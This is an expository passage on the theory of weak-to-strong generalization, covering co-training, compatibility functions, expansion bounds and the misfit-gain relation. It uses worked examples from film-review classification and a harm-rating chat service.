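A plain majority vote would still fail, because "no" is the more common label in every row. Blum and Mitchell's proof handles this by rebalancing the labels. If the learner changes a random 39% of the "no" labels to "yes", about 58% of the labels are "yes" in both rows of course pages, and about 42% in the other two rows. A majority vote then classifies all 1,000 pages correctly. A learner that doesn't know how many labels to change can try different numbers and compare the resulting rules on separate test data.

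In general, let $p$ be the share of course pages, $c$ the share of pages the rule marks, and $q$ the share of marked pages that are course pages. The rule misses a share $\alpha = 1 - qc/p$ of the course pages and wrongly marks a share $\beta = (1-q)c/(1-p)$ of the others. The method works whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, and

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)} .$$

So any rule with $q$ above $p$ is good enough, given enough unlabeled pages. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.05. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses the same reduction to prove that the student's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of unlabeled examples grows.

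The last column of the table shows what happens without independence. The supervisor still marks 60 course pages and 40 others, so its accuracy is the same. But now lecture courses and workshops hand out papers while seminars don't, and the links show which type each page is. After the same rebalancing, the majority label is "yes" for pages with a course number and for workshops, and "no" for the rest. The student mislabels 80 seminar pages and 100 workshop pages, making 180 mistakes, the same number as its supervisor. A few trusted labels could show that the workshop pages aren't course pages. But the weak labels don't distinguish seminars from people's home pages, because the supervisor marked neither.

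A chat service could try this with the text of a message as one view and the recipient's reaction as the other. Suppose the supervisor is the rater who marks every swear word as harmful. If friends react to friendly swearing the same way they react to other harmless messages, a student that sees only reactions can't learn the swear-word rule. But if some recipients block anyone who swears, the reactions contain the rater's bias and the student can copy it.

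Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate the result as a bound that a developer can compute. Consider the examples that truly belong to one class. If the supervisor is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of them and the student on a share $e$, independence means that the two sets of mistakes overlap only by chance. With two possible labels, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is

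$$d = e(1-\alpha) + (1-e)\alpha = \alpha + e(1-2\alpha), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{d-\alpha}{1-2\alpha} .$$

If the weak labels are wrong on 20% of a class ($\alpha = 0.2$) and the student disagrees with 23% of them, the student's error is 5%. When $\alpha$ is below one half, the disagreement can't fall below $\alpha$, and a student that reaches this minimum makes no mistakes. Training the student to agree with the weak labels therefore also reduces its error. Lang and colleagues' version also covers examples that the supervisor left unlabeled. The calculation requires $\alpha$, which can be estimated only from trusted labels.

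### How plausible is independence?

Blum and Mitchell at first call independence somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it. They then observe that their own theorem shows why it isn't. The pages form a graph with a dot for each distinct page text, a dot for each distinct set of link words, and a line joining each page's text to its link words. If the text and the link words each determine the label, all connected dots must share a label. The same reasoning applies to Yarowsky's 1995 method for telling whether "plant" means a factory or a living thing. The word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document, and similar phrases around it connect different documents.

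A picture with $k$ separate pieces allows $2^k$ labelings in which the two views never contradict each other. Under independence, any course text can occur with any course links, so all course pages form one piece and all other pages form another. That leaves four labelings: the correct one, its opposite, "everything is a course page" and "nothing is". Independence therefore implies that the two views share no other distinction, but on real pages they share many. For example, a Cornell course page and the links to it may both mention Cornell, which is enough to break the assumption.

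Co-training can be useful without perfect independence. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) found that methods using a natural, independent split of the features beat methods that ignored it. An artificial split sometimes helped where no natural one existed. Balcan, Blum and Yang later proved that a much weaker condition, *expansion*, is enough for co-training, given strong enough learners on each view.

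The assumption that each view determines the label can also be relaxed. Mey and Loog describe a result by Sridharan and Kakade in which one view may lack some information about the label that the other supplies. If that information is at most $\epsilon_{\text{info}}$, the bound on the error rises by $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{info}}}$, so even 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound.

Two views may not be necessary. In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017), the two classifiers can use the same data but come from different learning algorithms. They must disagree enough, because a classifier can only learn from labels it would have gotten wrong by itself. Without disagreement, co-training becomes self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses. The number of initial labels also has to fall in a middle range. With too few, the classifiers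 pass so many errors to each other that both get worse, and with too many, they have little left to learn from each other. Wang and Zhou also prove that the classifiers' disagreement and error rates eventually settle, after which further rounds don't help. But disagreement alone doesn't show which classifier is right. Two different algorithms trained on the swear-word rater's labels could disagree about many messages and still share the rater's main mistake.

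### Scoring rules without labels

Like the preference for boundaries in sparse regions, co-training's requirement that the views agree is a form of compatibility. Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, put such assumptions into a common form. A compatibility function $\chi(f,x)$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well rule $f$ suits example $x$, without using the label. Averaging over the distribution $D$ of examples gives the rule's "unlabeled error rate":

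$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{unl}}(f) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\chi(f,x)\bigr] .$$

For co-training, $\chi$ is 1 if the page classifier and the link classifier agree on a page and 0 if they don't. For a method that connects neighboring examples in a network, the unlabeled error can be the share of connected pairs that get different labels. Checking whether a model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation is also a compatibility test.

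The learner begins with a set $C$ of candidate rules and uses unlabeled data to discard the incompatible ones. Let $C(\tau)$ be the rules whose unlabeled error is at most $\tau$. In the simplest case, $C$ is finite and contains the true rule, which is perfectly compatible, and all labels are correct. To reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

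$$m_u = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln|C| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right] \text{ unlabeled and } \; m_l = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln|C(\varepsilon)| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right] \text{ labeled examples.}$$

The number of labels needed depends on how many rules survive, while the amount of unlabeled data needed depends on the size of the full set. The label requirement follows because a rule with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with $m$ random correct labels with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Summing this over the surviving rules bounds the probability that any rule with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $m$ labels.

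A straight boundary can divide 1,000 messages, drawn as points in a plane with no three on a line, into harmful and harmless in 999,002 ways. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula for $m_l$ gives about 350 labels if no division is ruled out. Suppose the learner believes that the true boundary has a wide margin, and sets $\chi(f,x)$ to 1 only if $x$ is more than some distance $\gamma$ from $f$'s boundary. If the messages form two compact, well-separated clusters, any line through a cluster passes too close to some of its messages. Only four divisions remain: all harmful, all harmless, and the two that separate the clusters. The formula then gives about 100 labels.

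Even that is more than this case needs, because the survivors differ so much. One correct label from each blob is enough to choose among them, and if the blobs are equally large, ten random labels include both blobs 99.8% of the time. If the messages instead fill a disk evenly, the margin test does little to narrow the candidates, so the learner saves few labels.

The true rule doesn't have to be perfectly compatible. If its unlabeled error is $t$, the bound uses the larger $C(t+2\varepsilon)$, and the number of unlabeled examples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The learner then picks the most compatible rule that fits all the labels.

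A rule with a high compatibility score can still be wrong, however. Balcan and Blum describe a network of two equal groups, with every example linked to all others in its group and only sparse links between the groups. Suppose each group has 500 messages, one group all harmful and the other all harmless, with 10,000 links between them. The true rule gives different labels to the two ends of all 10,000 links. If the learner has labels for five harmful messages, a rule that marks only those five as harmful splits only about 2,600 links this way. It fits every label and scores as more compatible than the true rule, but it is wrong on 495 of the 1,000 messages. Balcan and Blum avoid this problem by first grouping rules that give nearly the same answers. The bad rule then counts as a version of "everything is harmless", which contradicts the labeled examples.

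Practitioners often minimize labeled error plus $\lambda$ times unlabeled error. Balcan and Blum show that sometimes no value of $\lambda$ works. Suppose one rule has a labeled error of 0.5 and an unlabeled error of 0, and a good rule has 0.1 and 0.5. All the others have an unlabeled error of 0.6, and some of them fit the labels perfectly by luck. The good rule has a lower total than the lucky ones only if $\lambda$ is above 1, and a lower total than the first rule only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8. Balcan and Blum recommend a penalty based on how many rules are at least as compatible, because a small change in the compatibility score can admit a huge number of new rules.

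### Choosing among the survivors

A rule and its opposite are equally compatible with the unlabeled data if the compatibility score treats "harmful" and "harmless" alike, as margins and agreement between views do. Balcan and Blum prove that under conditional independence a single labeled example can be enough. In the simple case where the same rule applies to both views, a rule that flags a share $s$ of harmful messages gives different answers on two independent views of such a message with probability $2s(1-s)$. That probability is tiny only if $s$ is close to 0 or 1, and the same goes for harmless messages. So any rule whose answers rarely differ between views is close to the truth, its opposite or one of the two constant answers. The learner finds such a rule that isn't close to constant and uses the one label to choose between it and its opposite. If the label is wrong, the learner chooses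 the wrong one and misclassifies nearly every message.

Systematic errors are more dangerous when other meaningful distinctions also pass the agreement test. Suppose a message and its reply each reveal whether the message was harmful and whether it contained swearing. These two properties divide the messages into four separate groups, so 16 labelings pass the test perfectly, including "harmful" and "contains a swear word." A learner that uses the swear-word rater's labels to choose among the 16 will choose "contains a swear word." The unlabeled data still eliminates every rule that the two views don't support, and the specialists' two hundred trusted labels would easily be enough to identify the right one among the rest.

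A wrong notion of compatibility rules out the correct classifier. If the two blobs are the English and Spanish messages from the earlier example, the margin test keeps only "all harmful", "all harmless", "English is harmful" and "Spanish is harmful", none of which separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

When the labels are correct, the learner can protect itself against a false compatibility assumption. Balcan and Blum suggest ranking the rules twice, once by compatibility and once by an ordinary standard such as simplicity, and then alternating between the two lists. If the assumption is false, this requires only about $1/\varepsilon$ extra labels, or 20 at a target error of 5%. The protection depends on the labels contradicting the compatible rules, but weak labels contradict even good rules. If the tired rater marks 30% of messages as harmful, rightly or wrongly, the rule "all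 harmless" contradicts 30% of the labels. If the learner treats those contradictions as rater errors, they give no sign that it has discarded the true rule.

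## A film-review rule that knows two words: expansion

A student that disagrees with a weak label may be right, so weak labels alone can't show which rule is best. They are still useful if copying the supervisor's mistakes would make the student misclassify examples that the supervisor labeled correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a supervisor that checks for only two words.

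The supervisor is a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" in a review. It labels the review positive if "incredible" occurs more often and negative if "horrible" does. If the counts are equal, usually because neither word appears, it gives no label. The reviews came from the film website IMDb, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive.

The rule labels about 6% of reviews, or roughly 1,500 in the training set. Among the reviews it labels, it is right on 89.5% of the negative ones but only 67.1% of the positive ones. A positive review can easily contain "horrible", for instance in praise of a horrible villain.

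### Two students of the same rule

Lang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on these weak labels. One received a count of every word in the review. The other received a vector from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. These were their accuracies on the test reviews:

| | Rule | Word-count student | Sentence student |
|---|---|---|---|
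| Negative reviews the rule labels | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive reviews the rule labels | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative reviews without a label | – | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive reviews without a label | – | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |
| All reviews, after training on correct labels | – | 84.9% | 89.4% |

The word-count student copied the rule. It can fit every weak label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else, so training doesn't push it to use other words. On reviews with neither word, this student always predicted "negative", which was right half the time.

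The classifier failed because it could express the supervisor's rule exactly. It was capable of the task, since the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when it had correct labels. The sentence student couldn't express the rule exactly, because its vector blends the content of the whole review and no weighting of the numbers in it isolates two words perfectly. The closest available fit was something like the review's actual sentiment, which also worked on the 94% of reviews that the rule had left unlabeled. The sentence student reached 81.8% accuracy from about 1,500 weak labels, 18% of them wrong.

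### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

The theory behind this result began with co-training, in which two classifiers with different views of a web page label pages for each other. A classifier can teach the other something only on pages where it alone is confident. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) therefore requires that the classifiers don't run out of such pages too early. Among the pages of the class they are looking for, the share on which exactly one classifier is confident must satisfy

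$$p_{\text{one}} \ge \varepsilon \min(p_{\text{both}},\, p_{\text{neither}})$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, whichever pages the classifiers are confident about. If this fails badly, the classifiers may never meet a page on which one can help the other.

Balcan and colleagues illustrate how weak this condition is. Suppose page texts and link texts both fall into clusters, and each cluster of page texts occurs with only three clusters of link texts, so the two views are far from independent. If the network of clusters is well connected, one label can still spread from its cluster to the three it occurs with, then to the clusters those occur with, and eventually to the whole class.

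Their proof assumes that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong". In a rougher analysis without that assumption, wrong labels spread through the network along with correct ones, and this form of expansion does nothing to repair them. The damage is small at first, but once the classifiers have found most pages of the right class, further rounds mainly add pages of the wrong class.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) used expansion to prove that a student can correct its supervisor. They call two examples neighbors if slightly altered versions of them coincide. Expansion requires every set of examples within a class, up to a certain size, to have a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large as the set. They train the student to agree with the weak labels and to give neighbors the same answer.

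Copying a rater's mistakes makes such a student disagree with the rater more overall. Suppose the rater missed 100 of 1,000 harmful messages, and $c$ is 5. If the student copies 40 of those misses, the 40 messages have a neighborhood of at least 200 harmful messages, counting themselves. The rater missed at most 100 of these and so labeled at least 100 correctly. A student that treats neighbors alike must get those wrong too. Copying the 40 mistakes therefore avoids 40 disagreements with the rater but causes at least 100 new ones.

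The break-even point is 25 copied mistakes, because $5 \times 25 - 100 = 25$. A student that fits the weak labels as well as possible keeps at most 25 of the rater's mistakes, and a similar count shows that it adds at most 25 of its own. In general, Wei and colleagues proved that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{supervisor's error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the share of examples that a slight alteration can move into another class. With $c = 5$ and $\mu = 0$, the student makes at most half as many mistakes as its supervisor. The theorem requires $c$ above 3 and a supervisor that is wrong on less than a third of every class.

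This approach also helps in high dimensions, where training examples lie too far apart to be linked as neighbors. Wei and colleagues need expansion to hold only among all the examples that could occur, not within the training set. A neural network trained to give the same answer to altered versions of each training example can also be consistent on the examples in between. If a network can separate the classes with a wide margin, the amount of unlabeled data needed grows polynomially with the dimension, rather than exponentially as in the earlier cluster methods.

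They looked for such neighbors with an image generator. When they searched everything it could produce, they found correctly classified images close to the misclassified ones. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away.

### Neighborhood, robustness and expansion for reviews

The theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't cover the film rule. If a missing label counts as a mistake, the theorem requires the supervisor to label more than two thirds of each class, and the film rule labels 6%. Lang and colleagues therefore developed a version with three definitions of its own.

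Any symmetric relation can define the *neighborhood* $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of a review $x$, and for text the neighbors are fluent paraphrases. For a set $U$ of reviews, $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains every review that is a neighbor of at least one member of $U$.

*Robustness* describes how steady the student $f$ is across a neighborhood. The student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if a random neighbor $x'$ gets a different answer with probability at most $\eta$:

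$$P\bigl(f(x') \ne f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\bigr) \le \eta .$$

If $\eta$ is zero, no paraphrase changes the answer.

*Expansion* concerns two sets of examples, $A$ and $B$. They satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $B$ has

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B) .$$

So if $c$ is 0.8 and $U$ makes up half of $B$, the neighbors of $U$ must make up more than 40% of $A$. The condition doesn't apply to very small sets, and $q$ is the cutoff.

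To explain how the student corrects wrong labels, let $B$ be the reviews of one class that the rule labels correctly, and $A$ the reviews of the same class that it mislabels. Let $U$ be the reviews in $B$ that the student classifies correctly and robustly. Because the student is robust on these reviews, it gives their neighbors in $A$ the same answer, which is correct because the neighbors have the same true sentiment. If the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labeled reviews and $c$ is 0.8, it is also right on more than 72% of the mislabeled ones.

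The theorem requires expansion only for sets that a student of the chosen type could produce, such as the reviews that some linear classifier on SentenceBERT vectors gets right. Expansion therefore depends on both the data and the student, so the same reviews could support correction for one student and not for another.

### The bound on corrected labels

Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error on the labeled reviews of one class, $d$ the share of those reviews where the student disagrees with the weak label, and $\rho$ the share where the student isn't robust. If the correctly labeled reviews expand to the mislabeled ones with factor $c$, Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues gives

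$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho .$$

Without expansion or the robustness term, the bound would be $d+\alpha$, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the weak label or where the weak label is wrong. But this sum counts every corrected review twice, once as a disagreement and once as a supervisor's mistake, even though the student got it right.

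With two possible labels, the exact error is therefore $d + \alpha - 2\alpha s$, where $s$ is the share of mislabeled reviews that the student corrects. The theorem limits how far the student may disagree with the weak labels, which ensures that a robust student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled reviews. Expansion then guarantees that $s$ is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}c$, which gives the term $-\tfrac{3}{2}c\alpha$ in the bound. The last term accounts for reviews where a paraphrase changes the student's answer, since corrections may not spread through them.

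### One success and one failure

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities for the sentence student. Leaving out the robustness term, as they did, gives the following results:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement $d$ | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from the formula above | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter version of the bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
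| Student's actual error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the formula gives an error bound of $0.12 + 0.11(1 - 1.5 \times 0.848) \approx 0.09$, which is below the supervisor's error of 0.11, so the student should improve on the rule, and it did. For positive reviews, the bound of 0.37 is above the supervisor's error of 0.33, so it does not guarantee improvement. The student averaged 69.1% accuracy and the rule 67.1%, a difference within the normal variation between runs, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule.

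One experiment contains both a success and a failure, with the same supervisor, student and training method. The measured expansion distinguished the two cases, which is better evidence for the theory than a success alone, though it covers only two classes in one data set.

The exact formula also shows what went wrong, if the figures in each column are treated as coming from a single run. Per 100 labeled negative reviews, the student corrected about 9.5 of the rule's 11 mistakes and made 2.5 new ones. Per 100 positive reviews, it corrected about 13.5 of 33 mistakes but made 15.5 new ones. The student did overrule the supervisor on positive reviews, but was wrong slightly more often than right.

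With so little expansion, the tighter formula wouldn't have certified even a student that made no errors. That student would disagree with the rule on the 33% of positive reviews that the rule mislabels, and the formula would then give an upper bound of about 0.44 on the student's error.

The student's average accuracy of 95.5% on negative reviews means an average error of 4.5%, so the reported worst error of 4% can't come from the same five runs. The figures also leave out the robustness term, which could change the result. If more than about 7% of the negative reviews had paraphrases that changed the student's answer, the simpler bound would no longer fall below the supervisor's error. For the tighter bound, the limit is about 25%. The calculated values therefore fit the theory, but they don't guarantee the student's accuracy.

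### Robust on average

Earlier proofs, including that of Wei and colleagues, assume that the student gives the same answer to all neighbors of most examples. Few language classifiers meet this condition, because a review can be reworded in thousands of ways, and some odd rewording will usually change the answer. Lang and colleagues showed that their own theorems also hold for a student that gives most reviews the same answer as most of their paraphrases.

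If the student rarely classifies a review and its paraphrase differently on average, it can be inconsistent on only a limited number of reviews. For example, if a random review and a random paraphrase of it get different answers 2% of the time, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than 20% of their paraphrases classified differently.

In return, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. A set of reviews may have a large neighborhood only because of a few rare paraphrases. If those paraphrases change the student's answer, its correct answers don't spread. *Robust expansion* therefore requires the neighborhood to stay large no matter which small fraction $\eta$ of the connections we remove, weighting each connection by how probable the connected reviews are.

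### Reviews without a label

The sentence student was also fairly accurate on reviews the rule never labeled, and Theorem 4.2 explains this in a similar way. Suppose the student misjudges many unlabeled positive reviews. If the student is robust, it also misjudges their neighbors among the labeled positive reviews. Most of those have correct labels, so the mistakes show up as disagreements with the rule. A robust student that fits the weak labels well therefore can't be wrong on too many unlabeled reviews.

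For a robust student, and apart from sets too small to expand, the bound is

$$\text{error on unlabeled reviews} \;\le\; \frac{d - c\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)} .$$

With $c = 1$ this is the formula for co-training with independent views, so independence is a special case of expansion. The theorem requires the unlabeled reviews to expand toward both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled ones. Mislabeled neighbors help because a student that is right on an unlabeled review is also right on them, so some disagreement with the rule is a good sign.

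For unlabeled positive reviews, the expansion factors were 0.75 toward correctly labeled reviews and 0.55 toward mislabeled ones. A version of the bound that allows two different factors gives 0.33, and the worst observed error was 0.29. For unlabeled negative reviews, the factors were 0.16 and 0.98, the bound was 0.37 and the worst error was 0.16. Both bounds are better than guessing, but the one for negative reviews is fragile, because it would have roughly doubled to 0.73 if the smaller factor had been 0.14 instead of 0.16.

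The student was more accurate on unlabeled positive reviews (74.9%) than on labeled ones (69.1%). A positive review that repeats the word "horrible" is probably unusually hard to classify, and most positive reviews don't contain that word.

### Measuring expansion takes trusted labels

Real data sets rarely contain two reviews that paraphrase each other, so Lang and colleagues had to generate the neighbors. One negative review called the film "an incredible burden", and the rule labeled it positive. A paraphrasing model first reworded the review without using either of the rule's two words. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include "horrible", which produced a neighbor that the rule labels correctly.

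They then counted how often the student was right on the neighbors generated from mislabeled reviews, and divided this by how often it was right on correctly labeled reviews in general. That ratio estimates $c$ for one student, but the theorem requires the smallest ratio possible for any student of the same type. No efficient way to find it is known, because checking the expansion of all possible subsets is coNP-complete. Lang and colleagues instead trained five students, each on a different random 80% of the labeled reviews, and kept the smallest ratio.

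This shortcut can err in either direction. The five students may not include the one with the worst expansion, which would make the estimate too high. But each mislabeled review has many neighbors and the shortcut generates only one, which makes the estimate too low.

The procedure also needs correct labels at every stage to identify which weak labels are wrong and where the student is right. Lang and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on correct labels to discard paraphrases that had changed the sentiment, and a classifier of that kind is wrong on about 10.6% of reviews. So a developer can compute compatibility from unlabeled data, but not expansion. A chat service could estimate expansion on its two hundred trusted messages, but the estimate wouldn't cover kinds of message that the specialists hadn't judged.

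The direction of the measurement also matters. A version of the theorem by Wei and colleagues, adapted to the film reviews, depends on how many correctly labeled neighbors the mislabeled reviews have. For negative reviews, the measured value was 0.17, above the required 0.12. For positive reviews, it was 0.32, below the required 0.49. Lang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their bound still applies to the positive reviews, but neither theorem guarantees a correction there, and none occurred.

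Other researchers have since used the theory. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* (2025), Bai, Li and colleagues trained a student to outline overlapping cell nuclei in images of rat brains, using labels from a general image model that handles overlaps badly. They report evidence that the student corrected some of these labels and generalized to cases the labels didn't cover, the two effects that Lang and colleagues set out to explain. But Bai and colleagues first removed suspicious outlines by fixed rules, and made extra training examples by pasting one nucleus over another, so some of the improvement may come from these steps rather than from expansion. The proof for *COSMOS* (2026), a method in which separate clients send a server only their models' labels, assumes expansion and robustness.

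### Easy patterns that teach hard ones

Expansion doesn't tell a developer which data to collect. Shin, Cooper and Sala proposed a simpler quantity for this purpose, *overlap density*, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They suppose that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both supervisor and student can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both.

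In the film reviews, the word "incredible" is an easy pattern, and a detailed account of why the acting works is a hard one. When a review contains both, the rule labels it correctly because of the word. The student trains on the review with that correct label, so it can learn what praise of acting looks like and then recognize a positive review that contains only the hard pattern. It can't learn this from reviews with only the easy pattern, and the weak labels on reviews with only the hard pattern are too unreliable to learn from.

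Shin and colleagues connected this to expansion by requiring that correctly labeled overlap examples expand to mislabeled hard-only ones. Suppose the supervisor guesses on hard-only examples and gets half of them wrong. Suppose also that $c$ is 0.8 and that the student is robust, agrees with the weak labels on the correctly labeled overlap examples, and corrects all the wrong guesses. The bound is then 20%.

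Nobody marks which examples contain both patterns, so Shin and colleagues use two steps to estimate which ones do. They first treat the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they count as overlaps the examples whose representations align with those of the hard-only ones.

They tested the idea on 19 language data sets, with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion, and on nine data sets with hand-written labeling rules. In both, they varied the proportion of detected overlaps in the student's training data. The student's accuracy generally rose with this proportion. With few overlaps, the student could be less accurate than its supervisor, and in the best cases it was nearly as accurate as a student trained on correct labels. In simulated data, where they knew which examples had which pattern, most of the gain came on hard-only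 examples, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from real data is less direct, because the detected overlaps may share other traits that help a student. Shin and colleagues also say the real mechanism is probably more complex, with several levels of difficulty.

For systematic errors, the more serious limitation is that the theory assumes the supervisor is reliable wherever the easy pattern appears. A positive review containing the word "horrible" breaks this assumption because the word suggests the wrong label. So does a friendly message containing a swear word. If such cases are common, collecting more data with the easy pattern also adds more of the supervisor's mistakes.

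### What correction would require of values

The film rule mislabels a review because of a word that a paraphrase can replace, so the review has paraphrases that the rule labels correctly. The rater who marks every message with a swear word as harmful makes the same kind of mistake, and will label a friendly message correctly if it is reworded without the swearing. If such clean versions are common, a student that gives both versions the same answer can't copy the rater's mistakes without also misclassifying the clean versions. Expansion could therefore correct this systematic error, as long as the student's representation doesn't make swear words as easy to single out as word counts would.

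A mistake about substance is harder to correct. The rater who wrongly rejects the claim about vitamin D will reject it in any wording. If neighborhoods contain only paraphrases, all the neighbors of that claim are mislabeled too. Then $c$ is zero, and the bound is at least $d + \alpha$, which guarantees no correction. An unsafe program with a flaw that people can't see has the same problem, because renaming its variables won't make the flaw visible. Robustness doesn't help either, because a student that reports what a person would conclude may give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, as the person would.

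To correct such mistakes, an example that is hard to judge needs a neighbor that is easier to judge. A long program with a hidden flaw might be neighbors with a short program where a person can spot the same flaw. This works only if the two programs are equally unsafe and the student treats them alike because of their shared flaw.

Honesty and harmlessness would have to meet the same condition. The cases where people misjudge whether an answer is true or a request is harmful must have many neighboring cases that people judge correctly, and the student must represent both as the same kind of case. If people are wrong about a whole region of cases, a student can copy their errors there without contradicting any correct label.

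## A student that cannot copy all of its supervisor's errors

Expansion corrects a mistake by linking it to examples the supervisor labeled correctly. A student can also avoid a mistake because it is unable to reproduce it, as the sentence student partly did with the film-review rule. For a linear student, geometry gives exactly how much it improves on the supervisor.

### What the student keeps and what it drops

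Suppose a rater gives each message a harm score instead of a yes-or-no label. Scores count up or down from the average message, so they can be negative. Three facts about each message matter:

- $u$ is +1 if the message is polite and −1 if it is rude.
- $z$ is +1 if it contains a link and −1 if it doesn't.
- $v$ is +1 if the sender is a stranger to the recipient and −1 if they know each other.

All eight combinations are equally common. Suppose the harm comes from scams and scams are polite, so the true score is $u$. The rater, who is looking out for scams, also reacts to links and strangers and gives the score $u + \tfrac12 z + v$. The rater's error is $\tfrac12 z + v$. Because the three facts are independent, products such as $zv$ average to zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, $\tfrac14 + 1 = 1.25$.

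The student's only input is the text, so its representation contains $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. A linear student on this fixed representation can output any weighted sum of $u$ and $z$. If it minimizes squared error on a very large number of the rater's scores, it learns $u + \tfrac12 z$, because $v$ averages to zero for any given text. The student *inherits* the error about links and *filters* out the one about strangers. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which is lower than the rater's by 1, the mean square of the part it couldn't represent.

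The same argument works for any linear student. Let $S$ be the set of functions the student can express, and write $\|h\|^2$ for the average of $h(x)^2$ over all messages. A supervisor with scores $g$ and truth $f$ has the error $e = g - f$. This error splits into $e_{\text{in}}$, the closest function to $e$ in $S$, and a remainder $e_{\text{out}}$, whose product with every function in $S$ averages to zero. With enough data, the student learns the closest function to $g$ in $S$. If $f$ is also in $S$, that function is $f + e_{\text{in}}$, so

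$$\underbrace{\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} \;=\; \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 .$$

A developer can measure this gain without trusted labels. The supervisor's score minus the student's is $(f + e) - (f + e_{\text{in}}) = e_{\text{out}}$, so the gain equals the *misfit*, the mean squared disagreement between the trained student and the weak labels. As long as the student can represent the truth, a worse fit to the weak labels means a larger improvement on them.

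Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this with school geometry. Each way of scoring all the messages can be treated as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to their mean squared disagreement. The functions that the student can express form a plane. The truth lies on that plane, and the supervisor lies above it, off to one side of the truth. Training puts the student at the point on the plane closest to the supervisor. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a triangle with its right angle at the student, so by Pythagoras the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit between student and supervisor.

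The student's functions can also form a *convex* set smaller than the whole floor, like a round rug. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If the lamp hangs beyond the edge of the rug, the nearest point on the rug is on its edge and the angle there is at least a right angle, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues checked the relation on 100 simulated tasks and found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They then used small two-layer networks to supervise a twelve-layer network that predicts properties of molecules, training only its last layer, and the gain again tracked the misfit. On one data set, they estimated each student's error by subtracting the misfit from its supervisor's error, which takes some trusted labels to measure, and picked the student with the lowest estimate. This was the best of the eight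 students, though its actual error was 1.07, not the estimated 0.90. Their theorem allows for such a gap when the student can only approximate the truth or has limited data.

Classifiers usually output probabilities, and developers rarely train them with squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the triangle argument to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. These include the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probabilities of "harmful" is

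$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters because ordinary training minimizes $D(\text{supervisor}\,\|\,\text{student})$, while the guarantee requires the student to minimize $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$. If the student does this and can represent the truth, its cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) is lower than the supervisor's by at least the divergence that remains after training.

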